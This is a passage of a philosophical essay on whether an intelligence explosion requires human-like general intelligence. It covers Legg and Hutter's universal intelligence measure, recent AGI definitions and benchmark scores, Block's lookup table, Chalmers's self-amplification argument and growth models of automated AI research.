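### A measure that leaves people out

Chalmers assumes, for simplicity, that some measure assigns an intelligence value to any system. The computer scientists Legg and Hutter had already proposed such a measure, though some critics doubt that intelligence is a single quantity. Legg and Hutter collected psychologists' definitions of intelligence and looked for common features. They concluded that intelligence is "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and then expressed this definition mathematically.

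In their framework, an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, which is a number from 0 to 1, and the agent responds with an action. In one of their examples, the environment tosses two coins and the agent guesses how many will land heads. The observation is how the coins landed, and a correct guess earns a reward. The agent can learn from the rewards what counts as success, as a dog can from treats, so nobody has to explain the rules to it.

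The universal intelligence of an agent is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

The symbols have the following meanings:

- π (pi) is the agent. Formally, it is a rule that gives the probability of each action, given everything that has happened so far.
- μ (mu) is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward in the same way.
- E is the set of all environments that follow computable rules and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
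- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it, but for a trillion random digits there is almost certainly no short program.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment, which halves with each extra bit of complexity.
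- Σ means that one adds up the weighted rewards, and Υ (upsilon) is the total.

Some weighting is necessary because infinitely many environments can't all count equally. Giving more weight to simple environments also favours agents that prefer simple explanations, as intelligence tests do. For example, the accepted answer for the next number after 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits those four numbers and gives 58 for the next.

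To see how the sum works, suppose there are only two environments, A and B, in which the agent presses "up" or "down" each round. The reward for a success is 1/2 in the first round, 1/4 in the second, 1/8 in the third and so on, so the rewards for a perfect run add up to 1. Environment A rewards every "up". Environment B, which resembles one of Legg and Hutter's examples, rewards each press that differs from the previous one, counting the press before the first round as "up". Suppose also that the shortest program for A is 3 bits long and the shortest for B is 4 bits. Real programs would be longer, but these lengths give convenient weights of 1/8 and 1/16.

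| Agent | Expected reward in A | Expected reward in B | Υ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presses at random | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3/32 |
| Always presses "up" | 1 | 0 | 4/32 |
| Presses "down" first, then adapts | 1/2 | 1 | 4/32 |
| Presses "up" first, then adapts | 1 | 1/2 | 5/32 |

The last agent starts by pressing "up". If it gets a reward, it must be in A, and it keeps pressing "up". If it doesn't, it must be in B, and it alternates from then on, having missed only the first round's reward of 1/2. Its score is 1/8 × 1 + 1/16 × 1/2 = 5/32, which is the best any agent can do here. The agent that starts with "down" learns just as fast, but its first press is right only in B, the more complex environment. The agent that always presses "up" is a specialist that is perfect in A but useless in B. Legg and Hutter expect the chess computer Deep Blue to have a very low score because it is also a specialist.

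The formula doesn't compare the agent with a person, list human abilities or favour the environments people live in. Legg and Hutter wonder whether a person would score much higher than some learning algorithms, since much of the brain specialises in information from the human senses. They regard intelligence as the effect of whatever capacities a system has, which may include some that humans lack.

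The formula doesn't refer to inner states either. Because π is only a rule for choosing actions, any two agents that follow the same rule get the same score, even if one is a neural network and the other is a person pressing keys. Legg and Hutter say that understanding is relevant only if it affects performance somewhere, and that their measure already reflects any such effect.

The measure is hard to use. No program can compute K for every environment, so nobody can calculate Υ exactly. The agent with the highest possible score, which Hutter named AIXI, is also uncomputable. Legg and Veness (2011) acknowledge in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that turning the definition into a practical test "is not straightforward". K also depends on the programming language, and choosing a different one can change the ranking. In the toy case, a language that swapped the lengths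 of the two programs would rank the agent that starts with "down" first.

The measure also gives a tiny weight to AI research, which the forecast depends on, because AI research is presumably a very complex environment. An agent could therefore lose all its skill at AI research and keep almost all of its score. A defender might reply that an agent that learns quickly in most environments could learn AI research too. This is plausible for an agent with a very high score, but its ability to learn would then explain its success, and the score would only be a sign of that ability. The measure does help Chalmers, because it gives a clear meaning to the claim that one system is far more intelligent than another, however little they have in common.

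### What current definitions of AGI count

Researchers who want to assess real systems have mostly gone back to comparing them with people. They agree that performance is what counts but disagree about which tasks to include and which people to compare the systems with.

Morris and colleagues, in the Google DeepMind paper on levels of AGI, rate systems on performance and generality. A "competent" AGI does at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks. The "expert" and "virtuoso" levels require the 90th and 99th percentiles, and a "superhuman" system outperforms everyone. In 2023 they put ChatGPT and its rivals on the lowest of the five levels, "emerging".

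*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), by a later group at the same company that includes both Legg and Hutter, defines AGI and a level above it. The group uses "AGI" for a system at about the median human level on most cognitive tasks, and expects the first one to be superhuman at many of them. Artificial superintelligence, or ASI, must outperform large groups of experts in virtually every domain. The group imagines tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years, and an ASI doing better in perhaps a tenth of the time. The experts may use only the technology of 2010, since otherwise they could build an ASI and let it solve the problem.

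Genewein and colleagues allow a single ASI to consist of millions of copies working in parallel. Bostrom, by contrast, excluded the scientific community from his definition of superintelligence because it is not an intellect. If only outputs matter, the number of intellects seems irrelevant, so Genewein and colleagues' newer definition fits the performance view better.

The most detailed scoring system comes from Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*. They define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. To make this testable, they use the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human abilities that psychologists derived from how people's scores on different tests vary together. They adapt human tests for ten broad abilities, each worth 10% of the total, and give these scores for two of OpenAI's models:

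| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Vision | 0% | 4% |
| Hearing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

These scores are now old. In August 2026, the project page of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (November 2026) relies on their original table.

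In *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, Fourati (2025) objects to adding up the scores, because excellent mathematics can then make up for having no long-term memory. Fourati instead combines the ten scores in a range of ways, from the ordinary average to much stricter ones that a single weak ability pulls towards zero, and averages the results. This gives GPT-5 24% and GPT-4 7%. The idea is reasonable, since a person who could not form new memories would struggle with most jobs, but the exact figures are sensitive to the very small number that Fourati substitutes for any score of zero, which would otherwise make the stricter averages zero as well.

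Although Hendrycks and colleagues test only behaviour, they test for the particular abilities that people have, and they are wary of general tasks that a system might manage by "compensatory strategies". But an intelligence explosion could rely on such strategies. If a machine that can't form memories does research by keeping good notes, the research is just as useful.

The list of abilities that Hendrycks and colleagues use includes a sense of rhythm, musical judgement and skill with a mouse pointer, none of which seems necessary for improving AI. It also leaves out specialised professional knowledge, because they want to measure human-level AI rather than its economic value. A well-educated adult usually can't do AI research, so a machine could score 100% without being able to do it either.

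*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits the approach with fixing the ten abilities in advance, so that a system cannot pass because the abilities were chosen to suit it. But it adds that covering ten areas does not show that a system can cope with new conditions. Giving human tests to machines raises a related problem. A person's good score on a short test is evidence of many other abilities, because human abilities tend to be correlated. A machine's abilities may not be correlated in the same way, in which case its score is evidence of little beyond what the test covers.

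Burnell and colleagues have not published scores for any real system on their ten faculties. They think existing tests are inadequate, with large gaps in areas such as learning, attention and social cognition. Unlike Hendrycks and colleagues, they treat speed separately because it depends partly on the hardware. They prefer to assess a whole system with its built-in tools, but note the drawback that a model then seems more intelligent when given better software, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator.

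The software used to run a model can make a large difference to its score. In the ARC-AGI-3 test, a system explores unfamiliar environments without instructions and has to work out the goal itself. According to eWeek's *Every AI Model Fails This New Intelligence Test*, every leading model scored below 1% when the test launched, while human testers solved every environment on their first try. The scoring penalises extra steps heavily, so a system that takes ten times as many steps as a person gets 1%. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra later scored 62.7% with the organisers' standard software, and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. On the performance view, the second figure is more relevant, as long as people can use the same software when they put the model to work.

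After the release of Astra, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang declared that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said much the same. The AGI Society notes that neither defined the term. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, defines it as AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people can do with a computer. By this standard, he calls Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, because it still falls well behind people in parts of many tasks. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, describes a trial in which the research organisation Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. A model can evidently do extremely well on tests without being able to replace the people who do a particular job, and an intelligence explosion depends on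 particular jobs.

### Inferring intelligence from behaviour

Some philosophers and scientists think that the performance of current AI is already sufficient evidence of general intelligence. In a *Nature* commentary, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue that current language models are generally intelligent. They point out that we infer other people's understanding from their behaviour, conversation and problem-solving, without looking inside their heads, and that no single test is decisive. They see no good reason to treat machines differently.

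Johnson describes the three levels of evidence they consider. The first is basic literacy and adequate conversation. The second is expert performance, such as olympiad gold medals and PhD-level problem solving in several fields. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery, which they don't require because very few people achieve it. They conclude that the leading models have reached the first two.

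Four months earlier, Hendrycks and colleagues had given GPT-5 a score of 57%. The two groups were judging the same generation of models, and they disagree mostly about the standard. Hendrycks and colleagues require every broad ability that an educated adult has, while the other group allows a machine some gaps because no person can do everything.

Chen and colleagues reply to many objections, and Daily Nous and its commenters quote several of the replies:

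- Language models make things up, but people also have false memories and cognitive biases.
- A model of the world requires only the ability to predict what would happen if circumstances were different.
- Models need far more data than children do, but a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took a year.
- Models don't set their own goals, but neither would an oracle that gave accurate answers only when someone asked.
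- Models have no bodies, but we would consider an alien intelligent if we knew it only by radio.

The reply about goals seems sufficient for the forecast, because a machine that designs better AI only on request still designs it, and many people would make the request. The reply about chess is weaker here. It shows that machines that learn slowly can become highly skilled, but a machine that needed millions of examples to master a subject would be of little help in new areas of research, where few examples exist.

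The philosopher Daniel Story, commenting on Daily Nous, finds the reply about bodies inconsistent. Chen and colleagues define general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do, but when critics mention tasks that involve movement, Chen and colleagues call the demand anthropocentric. Story is right that they can't easily hold both positions. The forecast of a singularity avoids this difficulty because it requires only the abilities needed to improve AI, and one can ask directly whether that work requires a body.

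*AI and the human mind* (Vannacci, 2026), a reply also published in *Nature*, objects that the commentary treats people and language models as two comparable black boxes. It calls this symmetry "fictitious". We get our concept of intelligence from human beings, and we have no explanation of their cognitive behaviour that rivals intelligence. Engineers built language models to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word, and Vannacci thinks this mechanism explains what the models do without any intelligence. To establish that a system is an AGI, we would need evidence of behaviour that its known mechanism can't fully explain.

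The asymmetry is real, but the proposed condition is too strong. Any computer program's behaviour follows from its mechanism and inputs, so no program could meet the condition, yet Vannacci allows that AGI is possible in principle. Token prediction alone also doesn't explain why one model finds a correct proof and another produces nonsense, since both are predicting tokens. Leon Bergen, who co-wrote the commentary, told Johnson that we lack a detailed account of how these abilities emerged.

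The philosopher Tim Maudlin makes a better version of the argument in a comment on Daily Nous. He argues that when we attribute intelligence to someone, we infer the best explanation of their behaviour, and we should use all the evidence we have. A quick look is normally enough to tell that an apple in a shop grew on a tree, but it would not be if we knew that many people had spent years making things that look like apples. Similarly, we trust good answers as evidence of intelligence partly because we know that a human brain produced them.

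Maudlin is right that a system's origins are evidence about whether it is intelligent in the way we are. But someone who wants to know whether machines will improve AI should care how a machine works to the extent that this helps her predict what it will do next. She is like a hungry person offered a manufactured apple. If it tastes like a real apple and is just as nourishing, it doesn't matter to her that it never grew on a tree. That would matter only if the resemblance were superficial, as with a wax apple.

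### Block's lookup table

Maudlin's main example is a lookup table, from a thought experiment Ned Block published in 1981. Programmers prepare a computer for an hour-long Turing test by writing a sensible reply to everything the judge could type at every point in the hour, and storing the replies in a table. During the test, the computer finds the conversation so far in the table and prints the stored reply. It converses as well as a person only by looking things up. Block concluded that behaviour alone, however good, does not make a system intelligent, because intelligence also depends on how the system produces that behaviour.

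Nobody could build this computer. Even if the judge typed only 200 characters on a keyboard with 30 keys, there would be 30²⁰⁰, or about 10²⁹⁵, possible inputs, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. But Maudlin notes that the size of the table doesn't affect the argument. If an unintelligent system could produce the right behaviour even in principle, then intelligence can't consist only of producing that behaviour.

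One response, which Legg and Hutter mention as a proposal by David Dowe, is to require a machine to have a compressed representation of its subject as well as good answers. This rules out the table and restricts how the machine works inside, though it doesn't require the machine to work like a human being. Legg and Hutter themselves accept the consequence that Block thinks absurd. If a gigantic table could succeed in a huge range of environments, it would score highly, and they "simply do not care" how it did so.

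Block's example is a strong objection to a definition of intelligence, and many people will find it hard to call the table intelligent. It is a much weaker objection to the forecast. Suppose we somehow had a table with an excellent answer to every question about how to build better AI. Engineers could follow the answers and build the machines. Even if philosophers were right to deny that the table was intelligent, the machines would be just as powerful.

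The source of the table's answers is harder to explain. If people wrote them, the table would contain only designs that people could already produce, though it would deliver them faster. If a superhuman designer wrote them, that designer must have existed before the table, which would only pass on its work. The remaining possibility is that someone filled the table by testing enormous numbers of designs and keeping the best, but then the testing process would itself be the designer. So a table could help continue an intelligence explosion, but it isn't a plausible way to start one.

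A more realistic version of Block's worry does matter for the forecast. A language model is far too small to contain a table of all conversations, but it may have memorised the answers to some of the questions in a test. Its score would then exaggerate how well it answers new questions, which make up most of research. Burnell and colleagues therefore want private tests that no model has seen, with tasks in several formats.

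Here the mechanism matters even to someone who cares only about performance, because a system that relies on recall will probably fail when there is nothing to recall. But that would be a failure in behaviour, so suitable tests could reveal it without settling whether the system understands anything. Recall alone can't explain the recent mathematical results that Genewein and colleagues list, because the systems that produced them were working on problems that nobody had solved.

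## The view that only the abilities needed to improve AI matter

The singularity may not require machines that match people on most cognitive tasks, since a machine that had no sense of rhythm and couldn't make small talk could still be an excellent AI researcher. On a narrower view, only the abilities used to design better AI matter, and a machine could set off an intelligence explosion without any other human ability. How much narrower this view is depends on how many human abilities AI research uses, which is far from clear. The view also leaves open what an intelligence explosion would produce besides better AI research.

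### Chalmers's argument without intelligence

Some people doubt that there is any single thing called intelligence, or that one could compare it between a person and a machine. Chalmers therefore gave a version of his argument that mentions only particular abilities, which he calls cognitive capacities. One of them, G, is a capacity that systems can use to produce more of the same capacity. Programming ability may be an example, since a good enough programmer might write a program that programs even better. The other, H, is a capacity that we care about, such as skill at some kind of reasoning. The argument is:

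1. G is self-amplifying, starting from us.
2. G loosely tracks H in the systems that descend from us.
3. Therefore, absent defeaters, there will be systems whose G and H far exceed human levels.

To define "self-amplifying", let G(x) be how much of the capacity a system x has, and let G′(x) be the most that x could give to a system it creates. If our programming ability is 100 and the best programmer we could build would score 110, then G(us) is 100 and G′(us) is 110. G is self-amplifying if two conditions hold:

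- G′(us) is greater than G(us), which means that we can create something better than ourselves.
- G "strictly tracks" G′ among our descendants. If one system has 10% more of G than another, the best system it could create must also be at least 10% better.

The explosion follows by repetition. If we score 100 and build a system that scores 110, that system is 1.1 times as capable as we are. The best system it can build is then at least 1.1 times as good as the best we can build, so it scores at least 121. That system can build one that scores at least 133.1, and after n generations the score is at least 100 × 1.1ⁿ. Since ln 100 / ln 1.1 is about 48.3, 49 generations are enough for a hundredfold gain, and Chalmers needs strict tracking to hold only that long.

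Loose tracking is a much weaker relation. It requires only that, for any level of H, a high enough level of G guarantees it. If a hundredfold gain in H required a thousandfold gain in G, the gain in H would arrive after 73 generations instead of 49.

The argument doesn't depend on how the systems work or whether they understand anything, but it does depend on how we assign numbers to abilities. Strict tracking compares ratios, and it isn't obvious what it means for one programmer to be 1.1 times as good as another. Ord (2026) gives an example from chess in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. Chess computers have improved by roughly equal steps on the usual Elo scale. But each step on that scale multiplies the odds of beating a given opponent, so the same progress is exponential if we measure the odds instead. Chalmers accepts that any measure on which his argument works can be rescaled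 so that the argument fails. He asks only for a measure that fits our ordinary judgements well enough for the conclusion to be interesting.

The definition of "self-amplifying" also shows why the process could in principle start below the human level, since any system that can create something better than itself could start it in our place. If a program scores 20 and can write one that scores 22, and each later generation also improves by 10 percent, its descendants will pass our score of 100 in the seventeenth generation. Chalmers mentions a theoretical example, Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a program that may rewrite any part of its own code once it has proved that the change would be beneficial. Nobody had built one, and Chalmers saw large practical obstacles to using them as a path to AI. Evolution might be another, indirect example, since less intelligent animals had more intelligent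 descendants.

### A growth equation for automated research

Counting generations doesn't tell us how long they take. Recent forecasts use a growth equation instead. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes the idea behind it. Once AI can fully automate AI research, better algorithms let a company run more AI researchers on the same computers. These researchers find still better algorithms, and so on.

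Ord derives the equation from a 1995 model of economic growth by the economist Charles Jones. In that model, technology improves at the rate

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

If AI systems do all the research, the amount of research labour is L = C × A. Substituting this into the equation gives

dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

The symbols have the following meanings:

- A is the efficiency of AI, or how much research labour it supplies per unit of computing power.
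- t is time, so dA/dt is the rate at which efficiency improves.
- L is the amount of research labour.
- C is the computing power that runs the AI researchers.
- δ (delta) is the productivity of each researcher.
- λ (lambda), which is at most 1, measures how well researchers add up when they work at the same time. If λ is 0.5, doubling their number speeds up progress by only 41%, because they duplicate some of each other's work.
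- β (beta), which is greater than 0, measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find.

If C stays constant, the exponent 1 + λ − β determines whether progress speeds up. Above 1, each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the one before, and below 1 it takes more. Suppose that λ is 0.5. If β is 0.3, the exponent is 1.2, and each doubling takes 2^(−0.2), or 87%, of the time that the previous one took. If β is 0.8, the exponent is 0.7, and each doubling takes 2^0.3, or 123%, of the previous time. If the first doubling takes a year, the later ones go as follows:

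| Doubling of efficiency | Time if β = 0.3 | Time if β = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 10.4 months | 14.8 months |
| Third | 9.1 months | 18.2 months |
| Fourth | 7.9 months | 22.4 months |
| Tenth | 3.4 months | 78 months |
| All ten together | 5.8 years | 30 years |

Ten doublings make AI about a thousand times as efficient. With a fixed number of human researchers and no AI labour, the exponent would be 1 − β, or 0.7 when β is 0.3, so progress would slow down even in the more favourable case. Automating the research adds λ to the exponent, which in that case turns the slowdown into an acceleration. The values of λ and β are disputed. The equation also implies that efficiency becomes infinite when the exponent is above 1, but Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this.

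The step L = C × A matters most for the question of human abilities. It treats a unit of AI labour as equivalent to a unit of human labour, and so presupposes AI that can already do AI research as well as a human. Ord attributes this assumption to Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, from the research group Forethought, starts from a similar point. It argues that the first systems able to fully automate AI development could create dramatically more advanced AI within months, even with fixed computing power. These models therefore estimate what would happen once machines matched people at one job, AI research. They provide no evidence that machines will match people at it, or that it requires only a few abilities.

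Ord also points out that the equation doesn't describe growing intelligence. If a company has an AI as good as its average researcher, then after ten doublings of efficiency it could run about a thousand copies for every one it ran before, but none would be any cleverer. Ord calls this an "efficiency explosion" or, more precisely, a "labour explosion". He regards it as something of a lower bound, since the AI researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent, but he says nobody has yet modelled an actual intelligence explosion in this way. A thousand average researchers might together count as superintelligent under the definition Genewein and colleagues use, but not under Bostrom's.

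### How one missing ability can hold back the rest

AI research may be easier to automate than most work. Chan, Winter and colleagues point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) that AI research is done mostly on computers and has many clear measures of success. AI companies also know their own work better than they know other people's, and have strong commercial reasons to automate it. But research involves many different tasks, and machines may learn to do most of them long before they can do them all.

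Suppose that a project takes a team 100 days. For 90 of them, the team writes code, runs experiments and analyses the results, all of which an AI could do. It spends the other 10 deciding which experiments are worth running, which for now only people can do well. If the AI did its part instantly, the project would still take 10 days. In general,

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

where p is the share of the work that AI does and s is how many times faster than people it works. When p is 0.9, an AI that works ten times as fast as people speeds up the project 5.3 times, and one that works a hundred times as fast speeds it up 9.2 times. No AI can speed it up more than tenfold without taking over some of the remaining work. If AI could do 99% of the work, the limit would be a hundredfold.

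A similar limit applies to the algorithms that researchers try to improve. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) consider a system that must run two processes. If both need the same amount of computation and AI researchers reduce one to almost nothing, the total only halves. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" in such cases, with rapid progress until the part that AI can't improve accounts for most of the computation. A spurt also ends when an algorithm approaches the limit of how much it can be improved. For example, a program that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed.

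The tenfold limit is less firm than it looks, because it assumes that every project needs its full 10 days of human judgement. If experiments were almost free, a team might spend only one day choosing them and partly make up for the reduced judgement by having machines run many more, including some that a careful researcher would have rejected.

A formula from Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, shows how much this could matter. If L human researchers work with an unlimited supply of AI labour, their research output is at most

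L × (1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ))

Here α (alpha) is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and σ (sigma) measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. If σ is 0, the tasks must go together in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. When AI can do 90% of the tasks, the limits are:

| σ | Most that AI can multiply research output |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 times |
| 0.5 | 100 times |
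| 0.61, Tadepalli's main assumption | about 370 times |
| 0.83, the highest value Tadepalli considers | more than 700,000 times |

So a missing ability might hold research back severely or hardly at all, depending on a number that nobody has measured well for AI research. Chan and colleagues say we lack data on which tasks will remain hard to automate and how strongly they would constrain progress.

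### Why many copies of a weaker system may not be enough

In an October 2026 paper, Tadepalli criticises growth models in which enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli's example is Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. If research labour is a single quantity, some number of first-year computer science students would together do better AI research than Radford. Tadepalli finds this implausible, and the same doubt applies to a million copies of an AI no better than a first-year student.

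Tadepalli separates two ways AI can improve. Capability is the share of AI research tasks that it can do at all, and efficiency is how much work it does on those tasks per unit of computing power. Tadepalli concludes that, with a fixed number of human researchers and a fixed stock of computer chips, AI progress would keep accelerating only if both capability and efficiency improved fast enough.

Efficiency is not enough because research includes tasks that AI can't do. More copies of the student-level AI would finish the student-level tasks faster, but the team would then have to wait for Radford. As the tasks AI can do became almost free, nearly all the cost of research would come from the tasks that still needed people.

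Capability alone is not enough because computing power still limits the size of the workforce. Suppose a company has 1,000 human researchers and enough computing power to run the equivalent of 500 more. If its AI learns to do additional tasks without becoming more efficient, the company can spread those 500 over more kinds of work, but it still has the equivalent of 1,500 researchers at most. As ideas get harder to find, a workforce of fixed size makes slower and slower progress. Tadepalli compares gains in efficiency to population growth because they increase the number of AI researchers that the same chips can run.

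In this model, AI never learns to do every research task, but progress can still accelerate indefinitely if the share left to people shrinks quickly enough. If Tadepalli is right, an intelligence explosion doesn't require machines to match every human ability, even within AI research. But a fixed set of abilities isn't enough either, because machines have to keep taking over tasks that only people could do before. Davidson and colleagues reach a compatible conclusion with a different model, finding that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if automation advances fast enough.

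Tadepalli then uses recent data to estimate whether the two conditions hold. Each doubling of cumulative research effort makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, and the condition requires a little more than 2. The same doubling shrinks the human share of tasks enough to raise the limit on research output about elevenfold, far more than necessary. Both conditions hold in 49% of simulations that allow for uncertainty in the data. Tadepalli warns against reading this figure as the probability of an intelligence explosion, and puts more trust in the finding that efficiency is the tighter constraint, which holds in 80% of the simulations.

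This result would surprise anyone who expects a missing human ability to be the main obstacle, but it depends on measuring a task's difficulty by how long a skilled person takes to do it. Tadepalli assumes that an AI can do every task up to a certain length and none beyond it, and estimates that doubling this length automates about 60% of the remaining work. But some short tasks may be hard for machines. For example, an experienced researcher may need only five minutes to see that a line of work is hopeless. If such judgements are hard to automate, the human share of research will shrink more slowly than the trend in task length suggests.

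The model also has a version of the problem that Tadepalli finds in other models, because it still allows a larger quantity of work to make up for lower quality within a single task. Tadepalli acknowledges this and considers it easier to accept for one task than for research as a whole. That seems reasonable for a task like fixing errors in code, where many weaker attempts may be as good as one expert attempt, but less so for thinking of a new approach. The model covers only the computing power that runs AI researchers, so a shortage of computing power for their experiments could prevent an explosion even if both conditions held.

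### Whether the "self" in self-improvement is a mind

AI contributing to better AI is usually called recursive self-improvement. One system designs another, which may have little in common with its designer. Despite the name, neither Chalmers's argument nor the growth equation requires a machine that has a self and sets out to improve it, which would make an artificial mind necessary for the singularity.

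Genewein and colleagues address the point in a footnote. They use "self" in a purely structural sense, to mean that the process feeds back into itself, and say that one could equally call it "recursive auto-improvement". They describe three forms that it could take:

- AI systems write better code, or design better chips, for their successors.
- AI systems produce proofs, tools and other data that later systems can use or learn from. The program AlphaZero became superhuman at chess, Go and shogi by learning from games that it played against itself, while its basic design stayed the same.
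- AI systems divide up their work and specialise, which frees resources for more systems and further specialisation.

A system can contribute to any of these without having a concept of itself, and in the second and third it doesn't have to design anything. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly describes a process that can involve a whole research organisation, including AI agents, people, automated tests and computers. If anything improves itself in that process, it is the organisation as a whole, including its human members.

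Two other papers take the word "self" more seriously. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015) notes that a program that keeps improving itself may replace most of its own code, which makes it hard to say what the "self" is. To avoid this problem, it suggests reading the abbreviation RSI as "Recursive Source-code Improvement". The problem would matter to someone deciding whether to upload her mind, but the forecast only requires each program to be better than the last, whether or not it is the same program. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that self-improvement depends fundamentally on self-reference, and looks for the formal capacity a system needs for its improvements to compound rather than degenerate. This requirement is stronger than that of Genewein and colleagues, but a formal capacity for self-reference is not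 a mind, since a Gödel machine can prove theorems about its own code without experiencing anything.

A criticism from November 2026 is harder to answer. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) asks what the "self" is, and ties the answer to whatever replaces human judgement. When people automate an improvement process, they replace a person's judgement with some signal, and the process can be only as good as that signal. In mathematics and coding, a program can often check whether an answer is correct, and developers have used such checks to train models to do very well. Salvaggio argues that this success doesn't show that the models are getting better at the other things they would need to be able to do in order to improve themselves.

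Salvaggio adds that AI agents are usually copies of one model with the same training, so they tend to settle on the same ideas. If nobody redirects them, the result may resemble audio feedback, where a microphone picks up its own speaker until the sound breaks up into noise. The article also cites an experiment in which agents coped with the engineering side of research but failed to recognise when an approach wasn't working.

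Genewein and colleagues can accept most of this. They address whether the word "self" implies a mind, while Salvaggio asks how the machines will distinguish improvements from other changes. Genewein and colleagues also raise Salvaggio's difficulty, which they call the "evaluation problem". They say recursive improvement might stall or degenerate if the supply of good enough feedback doesn't grow as fast as the systems do.

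Some judgments require no mind. The rules of chess determine who has won, and a clock shows which of two programs is faster. No comparable test shows whether a research question is worth a year of work. Machines might still learn to judge this from the record of which past ideas succeeded, and Chan and colleagues cite early evidence that machines sometimes predict an idea's success better than experts do. If machines can't learn to judge well enough, people will have to keep doing it. The process could still be recursive, but the 10 days of work that only people can do would limit its speed.

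### Why an explosion in one ability need not bring the others

Ord illustrates growth with a microphone and a speaker, where the sound gets louder each time it goes round. The sound can get louder while the music disappears. Similarly, the ability to improve AI might grow explosively while other abilities we care about do not. Chalmers calls this a correlation obstacle. For instance, a system might keep getting better at programming without becoming able to solve social problems or make peace. He also suggests that, on some measures of intelligence, a more intelligent system would be better at calculating without being much wiser.

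Chalmers sums up his analysis as "self-amplification plus correlation plus manifestation = singularity", where manifestation means that the systems use their abilities. So even on his account, a self-amplifying ability isn't enough for a singularity. Skill at AI research might be enough to start an intelligence explosion, but a machine that was superhuman only at AI research would not be ultraintelligent in Good's sense.

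Cunningham and colleagues build this possibility into their model. They distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which help to produce everything else of economic value. Only the narrow ones feed back into AI research, so the broad ones don't enter the calculation of whether progress accelerates. Suppose that AI becomes 1% more efficient. The existing stock of ideas might then raise the rate of further improvement by 0.6%, and the better AI researchers might raise it by another 0.5%. The total of 1.1% exceeds 1%, so efficiency would grow at an accelerating rate.

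Broad capabilities would accelerate too if they kept responding to gains in efficiency as strongly as before. But suppose each 1% gain in efficiency makes them 0.2% less responsive to the next. In the model, subtracting 0.2 from 1.1 then gives 0.9, which is below the threshold of 1. AI would get better at improving AI at an ever faster rate, but its other abilities would not accelerate in this way. Cunningham and colleagues call their sharp division between the two kinds of capability a strong simplification. They think a narrow acceleration might also include much of mathematics and programming, and that progress could eventually spread to tasks that are harder to check.

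Other abilities may lag behind those needed to improve AI. Chan and colleagues note that an AI agent can quickly test whether a change speeds up its own progress, whereas advances in biology may have to wait for slow and expensive experiments. Ord argues that even unlimited computing power might not make current kinds of AI good at tasks where no algorithm can rate the results. Even after an explosion in efficiency, then, machines could still be worse than people at some things.

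An apparent explosion may also be the mastery of a single skill. Ord considers a system that makes fewer and fewer mistakes. As it approaches perfection, the time it works between mistakes goes to infinity, while the percentage of tasks it gets right rises only to 100. In Chalmers's terms, the time between mistakes does not even loosely track any ability beyond that skill.

Chalmers makes two replies to the correlation problem. First, G and H need not go together in every possible machine, only in some type of machine that people can build and whose successors are of the same type. Second, G doesn't have to bring H directly, as long as it brings the ability to create systems that have H. For example, a brilliant designer may be no happier than anyone else but better at creating happy systems. Chalmers considers the amount of correlation an open question, though he suspects there will be enough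 to make any explosion an interesting one.

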